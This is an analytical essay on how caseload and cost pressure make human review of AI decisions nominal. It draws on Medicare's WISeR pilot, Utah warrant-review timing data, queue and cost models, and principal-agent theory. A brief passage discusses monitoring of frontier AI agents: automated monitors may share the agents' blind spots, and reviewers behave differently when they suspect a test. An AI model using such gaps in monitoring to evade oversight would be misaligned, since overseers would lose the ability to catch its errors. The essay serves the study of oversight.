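# How cost and volume pressure weakens human review of AI decisions

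## What a human review step is and how it can become nominal

In human review, a person checks an automated decision before it takes effect or soon enough afterwards to undo it. Governments rely on it heavily. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the US states that are writing human review into their rules for public agencies. Spatola, a social psychologist, warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". Ben Green, who surveyed such policies, doubted that people can do what the policies require of them.

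Much of the doubt comes from volume and cost. Careful checking takes a qualified person minutes or hours, while an AI system produces decisions in seconds. An organisation usually buys such a system to save labour, so each minute of checking reduces the saving. At some point the person may still sign every file but change nothing. Courts have faced a version of this problem since long before AI existed.

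### Two review steps

A human review step is a point in a process where a person must examine a decision or output before or soon after it takes effect, and can change it.

WISeR, a pilot within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, includes a human review step. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the pilot in six states in January 2026. Doctors there can ask in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain procedures, such as knee surgery for arthritis, and private technology companies assess the requests. CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. If the software concludes that a patient's records do not justify an implanted nerve stimulator, for example, the clinician compares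 the file with the coverage rules and confirms or reverses the denial.

She does this under some pressure. The company normally has three days to answer, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* ties its earnings to denials that stand, with deductions for inaccuracy and lateness. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that within weeks of the launch, CMS wrote to the New Jersey contractor about 459 cases still waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. The contractor said it had since fixed most of the causes.

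The court example is the search warrant, which police must generally get from a judge before searching a home. An officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the evidence, and the judge decides whether it amounts to "probable cause", roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The Michigan State University textbook chapter *Fourth Amendment* explains that the warrant must also specify the place to search and the things or people to look for. The judge must be independent of the police. Because the hearing is closed, nobody speaks for the person whose home it is, so the judge's reading of the affidavit is the only check at that stage.

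In both examples nothing happens until a person approves, an arrangement that engineers call "in the loop". The alternative is "on the loop" supervision, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes as letting the machine act within limits that a person has set, while that person can halt it and audits a sample later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest, and expects it to decay into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. (Throughput is the number of cases a process completes in a given time.)

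### Removal, skipping and nominal review

An institution with more cases than its reviewers can handle may remove the human review step, skip it for some cases, or keep it for every case even as it stops catching errors. These outcomes look quite different to outsiders.

Removing a review step is at least visible. CMS plans to exempt doctors from review if their requests have consistently met the criteria, and anyone can read that rule and object to it. Removal can also be sensible where an action is easy to undo and a reliable automatic test exists. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends dropping case-by-case approval in those cases and having people make the decisions that set the limits.

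When review is skipped, a person checks some cases and others bypass the step. AI companies are an extreme case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal AI agents do, while automated monitors cover most of the rest. If an institution records which cases a person saw, an outsider can detect skipping by counting them.

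Nominal review is harder to spot because every file is signed and the usual paperwork doesn't reveal the problem. The review takes place on paper but has little or no effect on which errors get through. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for a similar arrangement, in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that scrutiny can lose its substance long before a failure exposes the loss.

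Skipping reviews and reviewing nominally are partly substitutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) observes that when the work exceeds the reviewers' time, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough reading, and fewer errors come to light in both cases. Which is worse depends on how many decisions are reviewed and what share of the errors in them reviewers catch. An office that reviews every decision but catches 10% of the errors has a better compliance record than one that reviews a random half and catches 80% of the errors in them, but it stops only 10% of all errors, compared with 40%.

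In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) define effective oversight as being able to detect faulty outputs and intervene appropriately. They borrow four conditions for it from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own faculties (not being exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Rules on human review mostly secure the power to intervene. A clinician with thirty seconds per file can still reverse a denial, but she doesn't have time to learn enough about the case to know when she should.

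### Four signs of nominal review

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, and it should be compared with the time the material takes to read. A twenty-page file of 8,000 words takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace, so if the system's log shows two minutes, the reviewer did not read the whole file. She may have read a good summary, which is sometimes enough. A logged time of half an hour does not prove that she read the file, because it can stay open on a screen while she is away.

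It also matters whether harder cases get more time, which an average review time doesn't show. Naito contrasts a patent application of ten pages and three claims with one of 120 pages, fifty claims and eighty cited references. An examiner who spends forty minutes on each has probably stopped adjusting to the material, even if forty minutes is a reasonable average. Electronic logs also make this comparison possible in court, and researchers in Utah have used them to study how long judges spend on warrant applications.

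The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer rejects or changes. It can be interpreted only alongside the system's error rate, which experts have to establish independently by reworking a random sample of cases from scratch.

The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer catches. An institution can measure it by placing cases with known right answers in the reviewer's ordinary work without her knowledge, as airport security already does with images of fictitious weapons. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents on programming tasks, shows why this measure deserves the most weight. It separates how carefully people believe they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. The public benefits from a review step only when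 the reviewer finds and deals with errors, whereas time logs are evidence only of visible checking.

Planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites evidence that planted defects can overstate detection and that people miss things more often when what they are searching for is rare. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor score on planted errors is therefore strong evidence that review is nominal, while a good score is weaker evidence that it works.

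### What a low override rate can and cannot show

A low override rate, which critics of deployed systems often point out, does not by itself prove that the review is nominal, because the system's decisions may be good. If ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those ten and approves the other 990.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Decisions overridden | Override rate | Errors caught | Detection rate |
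|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case correctly | 10 | 1% | 10 | 100% |
| Catches half the errors and rejects five sound decisions | 10 | 1% | 5 | 50% |
| Rejects ten files at random | 10 | 1% | 0.1 on average | 1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Three of these reviewers have the same override rate, and one of them is useless. So an override rate that exactly matches the error rate does not show that review works, and neither does a high one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends reading the figures alongside the cases themselves.

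An override rate well below the error rate is stronger evidence that review is nominal. A reviewer who overrides 1% of decisions when 10% are wrong must be missing at least nine errors in ten. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is true over a long enough run of decisions, but a short run may contain no errors to override. At a 1% error rate, the chance of seeing no errors is about 60% over 50 decisions and about 5% over 300.

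An institution can use the same arithmetic to decide when it could do without review. *Counting the Bandages* suggests supporting any claim that review is unnecessary with roughly 3/*q* error-free audits, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate, so a 1% tolerance requires 300 audits. In the paper's test, an AI drafter wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors, so a perfect reviewer would have overridden none of them. That result puts the true error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence.

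### Automation bias

Review can become nominal when reviewers lack time or when they are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that this bias causes. In an error of commission, the person follows bad advice, as when a clinician confirms a denial although a letter in the file meets the coverage rule. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker checks the two fields that the software highlighted and overlooks a wrong date of birth in a third.

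Measuring the bias requires care because people also make mistakes on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a method from a review by Goddard and colleagues. A person judges a case alone and then sees the system's recommendation, and the researcher counts how often the person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation.

It is not fully settled whether heavy workloads make automation bias worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera which concluded that cognitive load aggravates the bias, but the review also found it in people doing a single task. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting results on the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people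 are for the result. More time probably helps a reviewer, but an institution should not count on it to eliminate the bias.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain automation bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves every decision will also be right 99 times in 100, and may go months without seeing evidence that she should have looked harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the EU's Act names this bias and requires providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness seems unlikely to help much when a reviewer has a full queue.

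### A short guide to American criminal procedure

A drug case goes through most of the court steps that matter for the comparison. The outline below follows the US federal system, and state courts differ in detail.

Police stop a driver, find white powder, and put some of it in a field test, a cheap chemical kit that changes colour. *Assessing the Reliability and Impact of Presumptive Field Drug Tests*, from Duke's Wilson Center, explains that the chemicals also react with legal substances, so a positive result is only preliminary. A laboratory should then check the result with a proper analysis, which can take months. If the police also want to search the driver's home, they generally need a warrant.

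The driver is entitled to a defence lawyer. If a defendant cannot afford one, the court appoints one, and Congress funds the appointments, as Fox News notes in an outline of the federal process. The defence lawyer reviews the prosecution's work. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, defence lawyers can ask for access to the evidence and ask the judge to exclude anything that came from an unlawful search, so the warrant gets a second reading from someone with a reason to find fault.

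At trial, the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but few cases get that far. According to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, more than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty. They often do so through a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt and the prosecutor drops some charges or recommends a lighter sentence. A judge must approve the agreement after a hearing on whether the plea is voluntary and legally sound.

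In an appeal, a higher court reviews the case, usually with a panel of three judges. The court hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence, and the person appealing must show a legal error that affected the decision.

A guilty plea can remove several of these checks at once. There is no trial, prosecutors often require the defendant to give up the right to appeal, and the defendant may plead before the laboratory has tested the powder. That leaves a hearing at which the judge relies largely on facts the defendant has agreed to admit.

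### Why compare AI review with courts, and where the comparison may fail

The legal system has long had safeguards similar in purpose to human review of AI, in which a second person with the power to say no looks at a decision that could do serious harm. The warrant is probably the nearest match, since a busy official decides alone on a file that one side has prepared. Legislatures also set the budgets of courts and public defenders in advance, while cases keep arriving. Federal appeal courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year and publish workload figures that can be compared across years. Long court records sometimes contain natural experiments, in which an outside event changed the caseload (the number of cases per person or office) in some places but not in others. Researchers can use these to estimate how caseload affects review. The records are incomplete, however, and some federal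 courts keep no search warrant applications, returning them instead to the prosecutor's office.

The comparison with courts is weaker on volume. The number of crimes and police officers limits how fast court caseloads can rise, while AI can multiply submissions much more quickly. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. This difference matters mainly where anyone can easily submit more. A benefits agency that automates its decisions still receives roughly one claim per claimant, so the evidence from courts should apply better there.

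AI errors can also repeat. Overworked judges make different mistakes from one another, whereas one model used in fifty agencies may misread the same kind of document in all of them. Criminal justice has at least one close parallel in the field drug test, which gives the same false positives wherever police use it. Repetition makes a missed error more harmful, but it also makes the error easier to find with a random sample and possible to correct everywhere at once.

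Software can also do some of the reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours conventional testing tools where they exist, because they don't tend to make the same errors as a language model. AI reviewers are riskier. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and Naito objects that a checker that is only probably right needs checking too. Centuries of court practice give little guidance on how much of a reviewer's work such software can safely take over.

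## The arithmetic and incentives that reduce scrutiny

Suppose an AI system at a benefits agency decides 400 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or eight a day. A careful review takes six minutes and catches 80% of the errors in the files reviewed. A quick look takes one minute and catches 20%. The agency's one reviewer has 420 minutes a day for this work. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate most of the pressures on human review.

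| Use of reviewers' time | Files examined | Minutes needed | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at everything | 400 | 400 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Careful review of 70 random files | 70 | 420 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Careful review of 70 flagged files that hold half the errors | 70 | 420 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Careful review of everything (about 5.7 reviewers) | 400 | 2,400 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

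Skimming every case may be the best use of a reviewer's day if she doesn't know where the errors are, so a reviewer who skims isn't necessarily lazy. If quick looks catch 20% of all errors, they find more than careful review of a random sample, which catches 14%. If quick looks catch less than 14%, the careful sample does better. An agency that has never measured its detection rates can't know which method catches more.

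Flags might come from the AI's own confidence scores, or from a list of claim types that have gone wrong before. In this example, reading only the 70 flagged files catches twice as many errors as taking quick looks at all 400, and it would still catch more if the flagged files held only slightly more than a quarter of the errors. However, nobody reads the other 330 files, so any errors in them get through. A rule that a person must review each decision forbids this approach and, with one reviewer, pushes the agency towards quick looks.

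Making checks easier also helps. If the software showed the relevant evidence beside each decision and cut a careful review to two minutes, one reviewer could check 210 random files and catch 3.4 errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking must be easier for a reviewer than uncritical acceptance. It cites research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

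### The capacity condition

Naito expresses the general problem as an inequality, *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each needs at the depth the institution requires, and *C* is the reviewer time available. For the benefits agency, *V* × *L* is 2,400 minutes and *C* is 420, so it can properly review 17.5% of its decisions. It could also satisfy the inequality on paper by declaring that one minute per decision is enough. The inequality is useful only if the institution fixes the required depth in advance, using evidence about what it takes to find errors.

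Hiring may provide only temporary relief if submissions keep growing. Naito proves that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant amount of capacity, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity postpones this by 2.6 years if there is no further hiring. Six reviewers could handle today's 400 claims with 5% of their time to spare, but growth at that rate would use up the spare time in about ten weeks.

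Naito calls the condition "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity" and suggests calibrating it by plotting reviewers' workloads against missed defects and later reversals. The inequality is hard to dispute as bookkeeping, since reviewers can't spend more time than they have. But it doesn't specify how detection changes as the minutes per case shrink. Detection might fall steadily, or hardly at all until some threshold.

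Naito applies the argument only to fields with open submission, such as patents. Naito accepts that when a hospital's own staff use AI for diagnosis, more reviewers and better tools may keep up.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) presents a similar model in which software does part of the checking. If software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets done. This model also covers only capacity, not the error rate in unchecked work.

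### Why queues reward speed

Managers usually notice a queue before they notice a fall in quality. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes cases in order, cases arrive at random and review times vary. The average time a case spends in the system, including the review itself, is

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

A reviewer who averages six minutes per case can do ten an hour. If nine arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to decision is one hour. It rises to two hours with 9.5 arrivals and ten hours with 9.9. With ten or more, the queue never settles and tends to keep growing. Delays are so long near full capacity because the reviewer can't use idle minutes to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. When several arrive together, she falls behind and has almost no spare time to catch up.

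This makes small cuts in review time very attractive. With 9.9 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who takes five minutes instead of six reduces the average turnaround from ten hours to 29 minutes. One-minute reviews reduce it to 72 seconds, but she then misses 80% of the errors instead of 20%.

Her manager will see the shorter queue but probably not the extra errors. Waiting times appear in the office's figures immediately, and applicants complain about delay, whereas a missed error looks like any other decision until somebody challenges it. The recorded error rate may even fall because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors its reviewers detect. If the agency switched from carefully reviewing all 400 decisions to glancing at them, recorded errors would fall from 6.4 a day to 1.6. Someone reading the log could conclude that the AI's error rate had dropped from 1.6% to 0.4%,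 although it had stayed at 2%.

### When review is worth its cost

An agency with no queue still has to decide whether review is worth paying for. Review pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of review,

where the loss is whatever catching the error would avoid. Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute. A careful review costs $6 and catches an error in 1.6% of files (2% × 80%), so it pays for itself if an error costs more than $375. A quick look pays above $250. For losses between $250 and about $417 the quick look is the better buy. Above that the careful review is better, because the extra five minutes catch enough additional errors to cover their cost.

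More accurate AI weakens the financial case for review. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a careful review takes as long as before but breaks even only if an error costs at least $3,750.

*Counting the Bandages* develops this into a model in which the reviewer chooses how long to look and each extra minute finds less. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that escapes takes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the error rate shortens her checks as the AI improves, and the share of outputs with an escaped error stays at 0.85%. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile. The constant escape rate depends on the assumed relationship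 between checking time and detection. Under other assumptions, the rate changes as the AI improves.

An agency's incentive to review decisions also depends on how much of the harm from errors it bears. Suppose a wrongly refused claim does $5,000 of harm, but only $200 of that falls on the agency because few claimants appeal. Careful review costs $6 per file and prevents $80 of harm on average, but it saves the agency only $3.20. Quick looks also lose the agency money, saving it 80 cents for each dollar spent. An agency that cared only about its own budget would therefore drop review altogether, even though the total harm prevented by careful review is more than thirteen times its cost.

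Naito notes that the people harmed by undetected errors, such as patients and litigants, often never appear before the institution that made the errors. In criminal justice, the defendant suffers most of the harm from a wrongful conviction, while the court pays for the hearing that might have prevented it. Making institutions liable for their errors, or making appeals easier, would shift some of the loss back to them.

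### When the AI is accurate enough

Cutting review is often the right decision once the AI is accurate enough. At an error rate of 0.02%, the benefits system would make one mistake every twelve or thirteen working days. Careful review of every decision would still take 5.7 reviewers and cost $37,500 for each error caught. The agency could probably prevent more harm by spending that money elsewhere.

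Reviewers can also introduce errors, which the simple cost condition leaves out. Suppose the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors but wrongly reverses 1% of its sound decisions. Over 400 decisions, she removes about 0.3 errors and adds four. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a Wharton programme with the business professors Gérard Cachon and Alex Moehring, questions the assumption that people and AI together always do better than either alone.

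Naito answers that the total number of failures is what matters. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. That is correct, but it doesn't show that reviewing each application is worthwhile, because the cost condition applies to each decision separately, so volume cancels out. The argument better supports limiting the number of submissions, as Naito proposes.

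The harder problem for the defender is knowing the error rate, because an average can hide large differences between cases. In the benefits example, 5.7% of flagged files contain errors, compared with 1.2% of the rest. If an error costs $400, careful review is clearly worthwhile for the flagged files, but even a quick look at the others costs slightly more than it saves. The agency should therefore cut review only for the unflagged files.

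Establishing that an error rate is low also requires checking. At the 0.85% threshold, the 3/*q* rule calls for about 350 error-free audits. Trusting the AI too much also loses more time than trusting it too little. In the model from *Counting the Bandages*, with an AI that is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of recorded time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the consequences. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes.

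### Paying reviewers for speed or accuracy

A reviewer's incentives may differ from the agency's. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure one part of the work but not another. For example, it describes how teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative thinking and teach what the test covers. It also describes how factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality if volume is easy to measure and quality isn't.

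The problem arises because speed and accuracy compete for the same attention. If the benefits agency paid its reviewer $1 for each closed file, she would earn $400 a day from quick looks but only $70 from careful reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in some jobs the best contract pays a fixed wage and gives no reward for the part the employer can measure. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, any reward for speed draws all the worker's attention away from accuracy. On a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she will follow instructions.

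Real reviewers are less extreme than this, since many take pride in their work or fear blame for mistakes. The paper's more general result, which is easier to apply, is that rewards for speed should be weaker when accuracy is harder to measure. A fixed salary doesn't remove the problem if it comes with a daily quota, because the reviewer must then work fast to keep her job.

Paying reviewers for accuracy instead becomes expensive as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Whether or not rare errors affect attention, a reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. In the benefits example, careful review makes a decision 1.2 percentage points more likely to be right than a quick look does. If the reviewer would want $5 for the extra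 five minutes, a bonus for each correct decision would have to exceed $417 to make careful review worthwhile, and the agency would pay it on nearly every file. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to exceed $4,000.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that bases pay only on observed accuracy, however elaborate, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and that the employer can't fine them, so it probably overstates the difficulty of motivating conscientious professionals. It does show why random spot checks give reviewers little reason to work hard when nearly all of the checked decisions were right anyway. The paper proposes planting errors so that the reward for checking carefully no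 longer depends on how often the AI fails.

### Packer's assembly line and obstacle course

Criminal lawyers have long argued about how much checking a busy system should do. Herbert Packer, an American law professor, described two opposing answers in *Two Models of the Criminal Process* (1964). He meant them as aids to analysis and did not think either described a real court.

Herbert Packer's Crime Control Model works like an assembly line. Cases move past fixed stations, where workers each perform a small routine operation, until every case becomes "a closed file". With many cases and few resources, the system needs speed and finality. Officials therefore prefer police questioning to courtroom examination and rely on guilty pleas to keep fact-finding by courts to a minimum.

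The Due Process Model is like an obstacle course, in which each stage makes it difficult to take the accused further. Packer compares it to a factory that produces less because it spends a substantial part of its resources on quality control.

The assembly line depends on trusting its early stages. If police and prosecutors have already screened out people who are probably innocent, later stages can be perfunctory without much loss of efficiency. Packer calls this attitude a presumption of guilt and describes it as a prediction that may well be accurate. The presumption of innocence is an instruction to treat guilt as an open question whatever the odds. Likewise, a rule requiring human review of AI decisions is an instruction to examine the file even if the prediction that "the system is right 98% of the time" is accurate.

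The cost condition fits the assembly line better because, under that condition, catching errors is the only benefit of review. Supporters of the Due Process Model also want obstacles to restrain official power. They could consistently defend a review step that costs more than the errors it prevents would have, though a step that never changes anything would not restrain anybody.

### The rival prediction

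If limited time is what reduces scrutiny, scrutiny should fall as the number of cases per reviewer rises and recover when caseloads fall. Alternatively, habits and shared interests may determine how much scrutiny cases get, whatever the volume. Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers who work together every week learn the usual outcome for each kind of case, and all of them may prefer to reach it quickly even when the court isn't busy. The political scientist Milton Heumann made a similar argument about guilty pleas.

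Packer's work also partly supports this view. A reviewer who trusts the earlier stages has little reason to look harder just because she has time. Packer also warned that court rulings against improper practices achieve little unless the officials running the process are generally willing to follow them.

A fall in caseload should help show which of the two predictions is right. If the benefits agency's claims dropped from 400 to 200 a day, its reviewer would have 2.1 minutes for each. She should use the extra time and catch more errors if volume had been holding her back, but if she works from habit, she will still spend a minute on each claim and finish by midday.

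Even then, volume may have created the habit of skimming. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) modelled a consumer lending centre at a major British bank, calibrated with the centre's records, interviews and observation. In the model, temporary increases in demand permanently lowered service standards, partly because of how the organisation set its quality goals. The study covered customer service at one bank, so the result may not carry over to error detection. If it does, a reviewer who learned to skim during a busy year may go on skimming after the queue has gone, and a study that begins when caseloads fall would wrongly suggest that volume had never mattered.

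## How closely judges and examiners review as caseloads rise

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system that logs, to the second, when the judge opens an application and when she decides it. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley used these logs to study 33,465 applications that about 120 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020.

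The judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and a tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. In that time the judge had to read the officer's affidavit, decide whether it showed probable cause, and issue the warrant.

### What a judge can read in three minutes

Adults read non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, the median approved affidavit in Utah, which has 979 words, takes just over four minutes to read, so a judge who spent the typical three minutes on it would not have finished.

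The judge may still have read the relevant parts. Much of an affidavit is standard wording or an account of the officer's training and experience. De Figueiredo and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts of each case, and the median extract was 465 words, which takes the average adult about two minutes to read. Judges probably read legal documents faster. A judge who went straight to the facts could have read them once and had about a minute left to think.

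The fastest reviews are harder to defend. An average reader gets through 226 words in 57 seconds, which is not enough to finish even the shortest affidavit in the data, at 279 words. Some of these quick approvals were of resubmissions, or of near-copies that police filed together for several suspects, but many seem to have no such explanation.

A careful reader should also take longer over a longer document. In Utah, the correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time was just 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the length of the facts alone, it was 0.066. Miguel de Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading".

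The correlation probably makes the judges look worse than they were. Extreme values distort this kind of statistic, and the researchers kept every review of up to 60 hours. If a judge opened a file, went to dinner and approved it afterwards, the recorded review time would include the dinner. Medians are much less sensitive to such cases, and the medians for different types of crime look more reasonable.

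| Type of crime | Median affidavit (words) | Median time to approve | Speed needed to read it all (words a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Drugs (31 warrants) | 852 | 2 min 8 s | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |
| Vice | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |

Judges took some account of length across warrant types. They spent nearly twice as long on vice cases as on motor vehicle cases, which are mostly requests to test a driver's blood for alcohol. The reading speeds in the last column are fast but possible for a practised reader. Within each type, however, de Figueiredo and colleagues found little relationship between length and time. Judges seem to have spent a usual amount of time on each kind of warrant, with little extra for unusually long ones.

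Routine cases alone do not explain the short median. Excluding the drink-driving warrants raised it by only 21 seconds, and excluding affidavits that closely resembled others lowered it slightly.

### What the approval rate leaves open

Nobody knows how many of the Utah applications deserved approval, so the 98% figure cannot show how many were wrongly approved. The system keeps the text of approved applications only, and the researchers did not try to judge probable cause across the whole set. They read samples by hand, including 40 warrants that judges had approved in a minute or less. They found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence, or contained important errors that the judge had missed, but the samples do not show how often review failed.

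The 98% also includes applications that a judge first refused and an officer then improved. If a refusal makes the officer supply a missing fact, the review has worked. In a review of the article for Jotwell, a site where academics discuss new legal scholarship, Maximo Langer points out that the first-time approval rate drops to about 90% when the count includes applications that officers withdrew before a decision.

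Differences between judges are more informative. Some approved nearly every application, most turned down at least 4% or 5%, and some approved less than 80%. Judges in a district take turns on call, so over several years they should see a broadly similar mix of applications. A judge who approves everything has therefore probably let through applications that her colleagues would have stopped. An agency could compare its AI reviewers in the same way, even before it has measured the system's error rate.

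Judges also took longer to refuse applications (a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds) than to approve them (2 minutes 50 seconds). In principle a refusal could be quicker, because one missing element justifies it, whereas an approval requires every element. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open a file expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Paperwork may account for part of the gap, because a judge who refuses must give a reason, while a judge who approves returns a warrant that the software has mostly filled in.

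Judges rarely find out that they made a mistake. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69% of cases. Judges also don't usually learn whether the police found what they were looking for.

### Five explanations for fast approval

Only one of the five explanations that de Figueiredo and colleagues offer is about workload.

In a warrant hearing, the judge hears only from the police and may come to rely on their account. In a Virginia survey from the 1970s, some judges reasoned that the police know the facts best, so the magistrate "should generally issue the warrant".

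Judges also see the same officers every week. A judge learns which of them write reliable affidavits, and she may not want to strain a working relationship by refusing a request. Trusting an officer with a good record is partly a sensible use of information, but it also means that his mistakes get less scrutiny. People can come to trust an AI system in the same way.

Officers want their searches approved quickly, so they learn what judges will accept. This can raise approval rates legitimately, by discouraging weak applications, but officers can also learn which phrases get a warrant approved.

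Warrant applications are repetitive, and people read familiar documents faster. Research on reading suggests that they also take in less when they speed up. Elections might also make judges reluctant to refuse warrants, because they may not want to look soft on crime, but the authors doubt that this has much effect in Utah. Judges there have no opponent when they face a vote, and a refused warrant is unlikely to make the news.

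Workload also puts pressure on review. Utah judges call their time on warrant duty "Signing Week". The judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, first court appearances and bail, some of it late at night. Some requests can't wait because a suspected drunk driver's body is breaking down the alcohol that would serve as evidence.

### The Utah judiciary's reply

The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In a statement in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the authors chose not to correct them. According to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

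The judiciary's 12 minutes is a mean and the study's three minutes is a median, so both can be accurate. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the median is three minutes and the mean is 12. The study's mean was 22 minutes 45 seconds with every case included and about nine minutes without the 17 longest, and the judiciary's figure falls between the two. KSL NewsRadio made the figures harder to reconcile by reporting the three-minute median as an average.

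So the 12-minute figure doesn't refute the finding that half of all reviews took about three minutes or less. To refute it, the judiciary would have to publish its own median or show that the logs are wrong.

The review times in the logs could be wrong. Some judges had reported that the software threw them out during a review, and people who saw early results worried that this restarted the clock and made reviews look shorter than they were. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that restarted clocks would probably not show up in their copy of the data. The logs can also overstate review time, because the clock keeps running while a file is open.

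### Why Utah cannot settle the caseload question

The study documents fast review. It does not show that caseload caused it.

Some evidence is consistent with caseload pressure. Utah has about five trial judges for every 100,000 people, roughly half the national average. Applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, partly because the electronic system made it easier to apply.

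Other facts fit better with habit than with rising volume. Some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, who presumably faced a similar load when their turn came. Quick approval also predates smartphones and electronic applications. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. If rising volume were the main cause, one would expect judges forty years ago to have taken longer.

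A better test would compare the same judges in busy and quiet weeks, or use a natural experiment, such as the one that began in the federal appeals courts in 2002.

### The immigration surge

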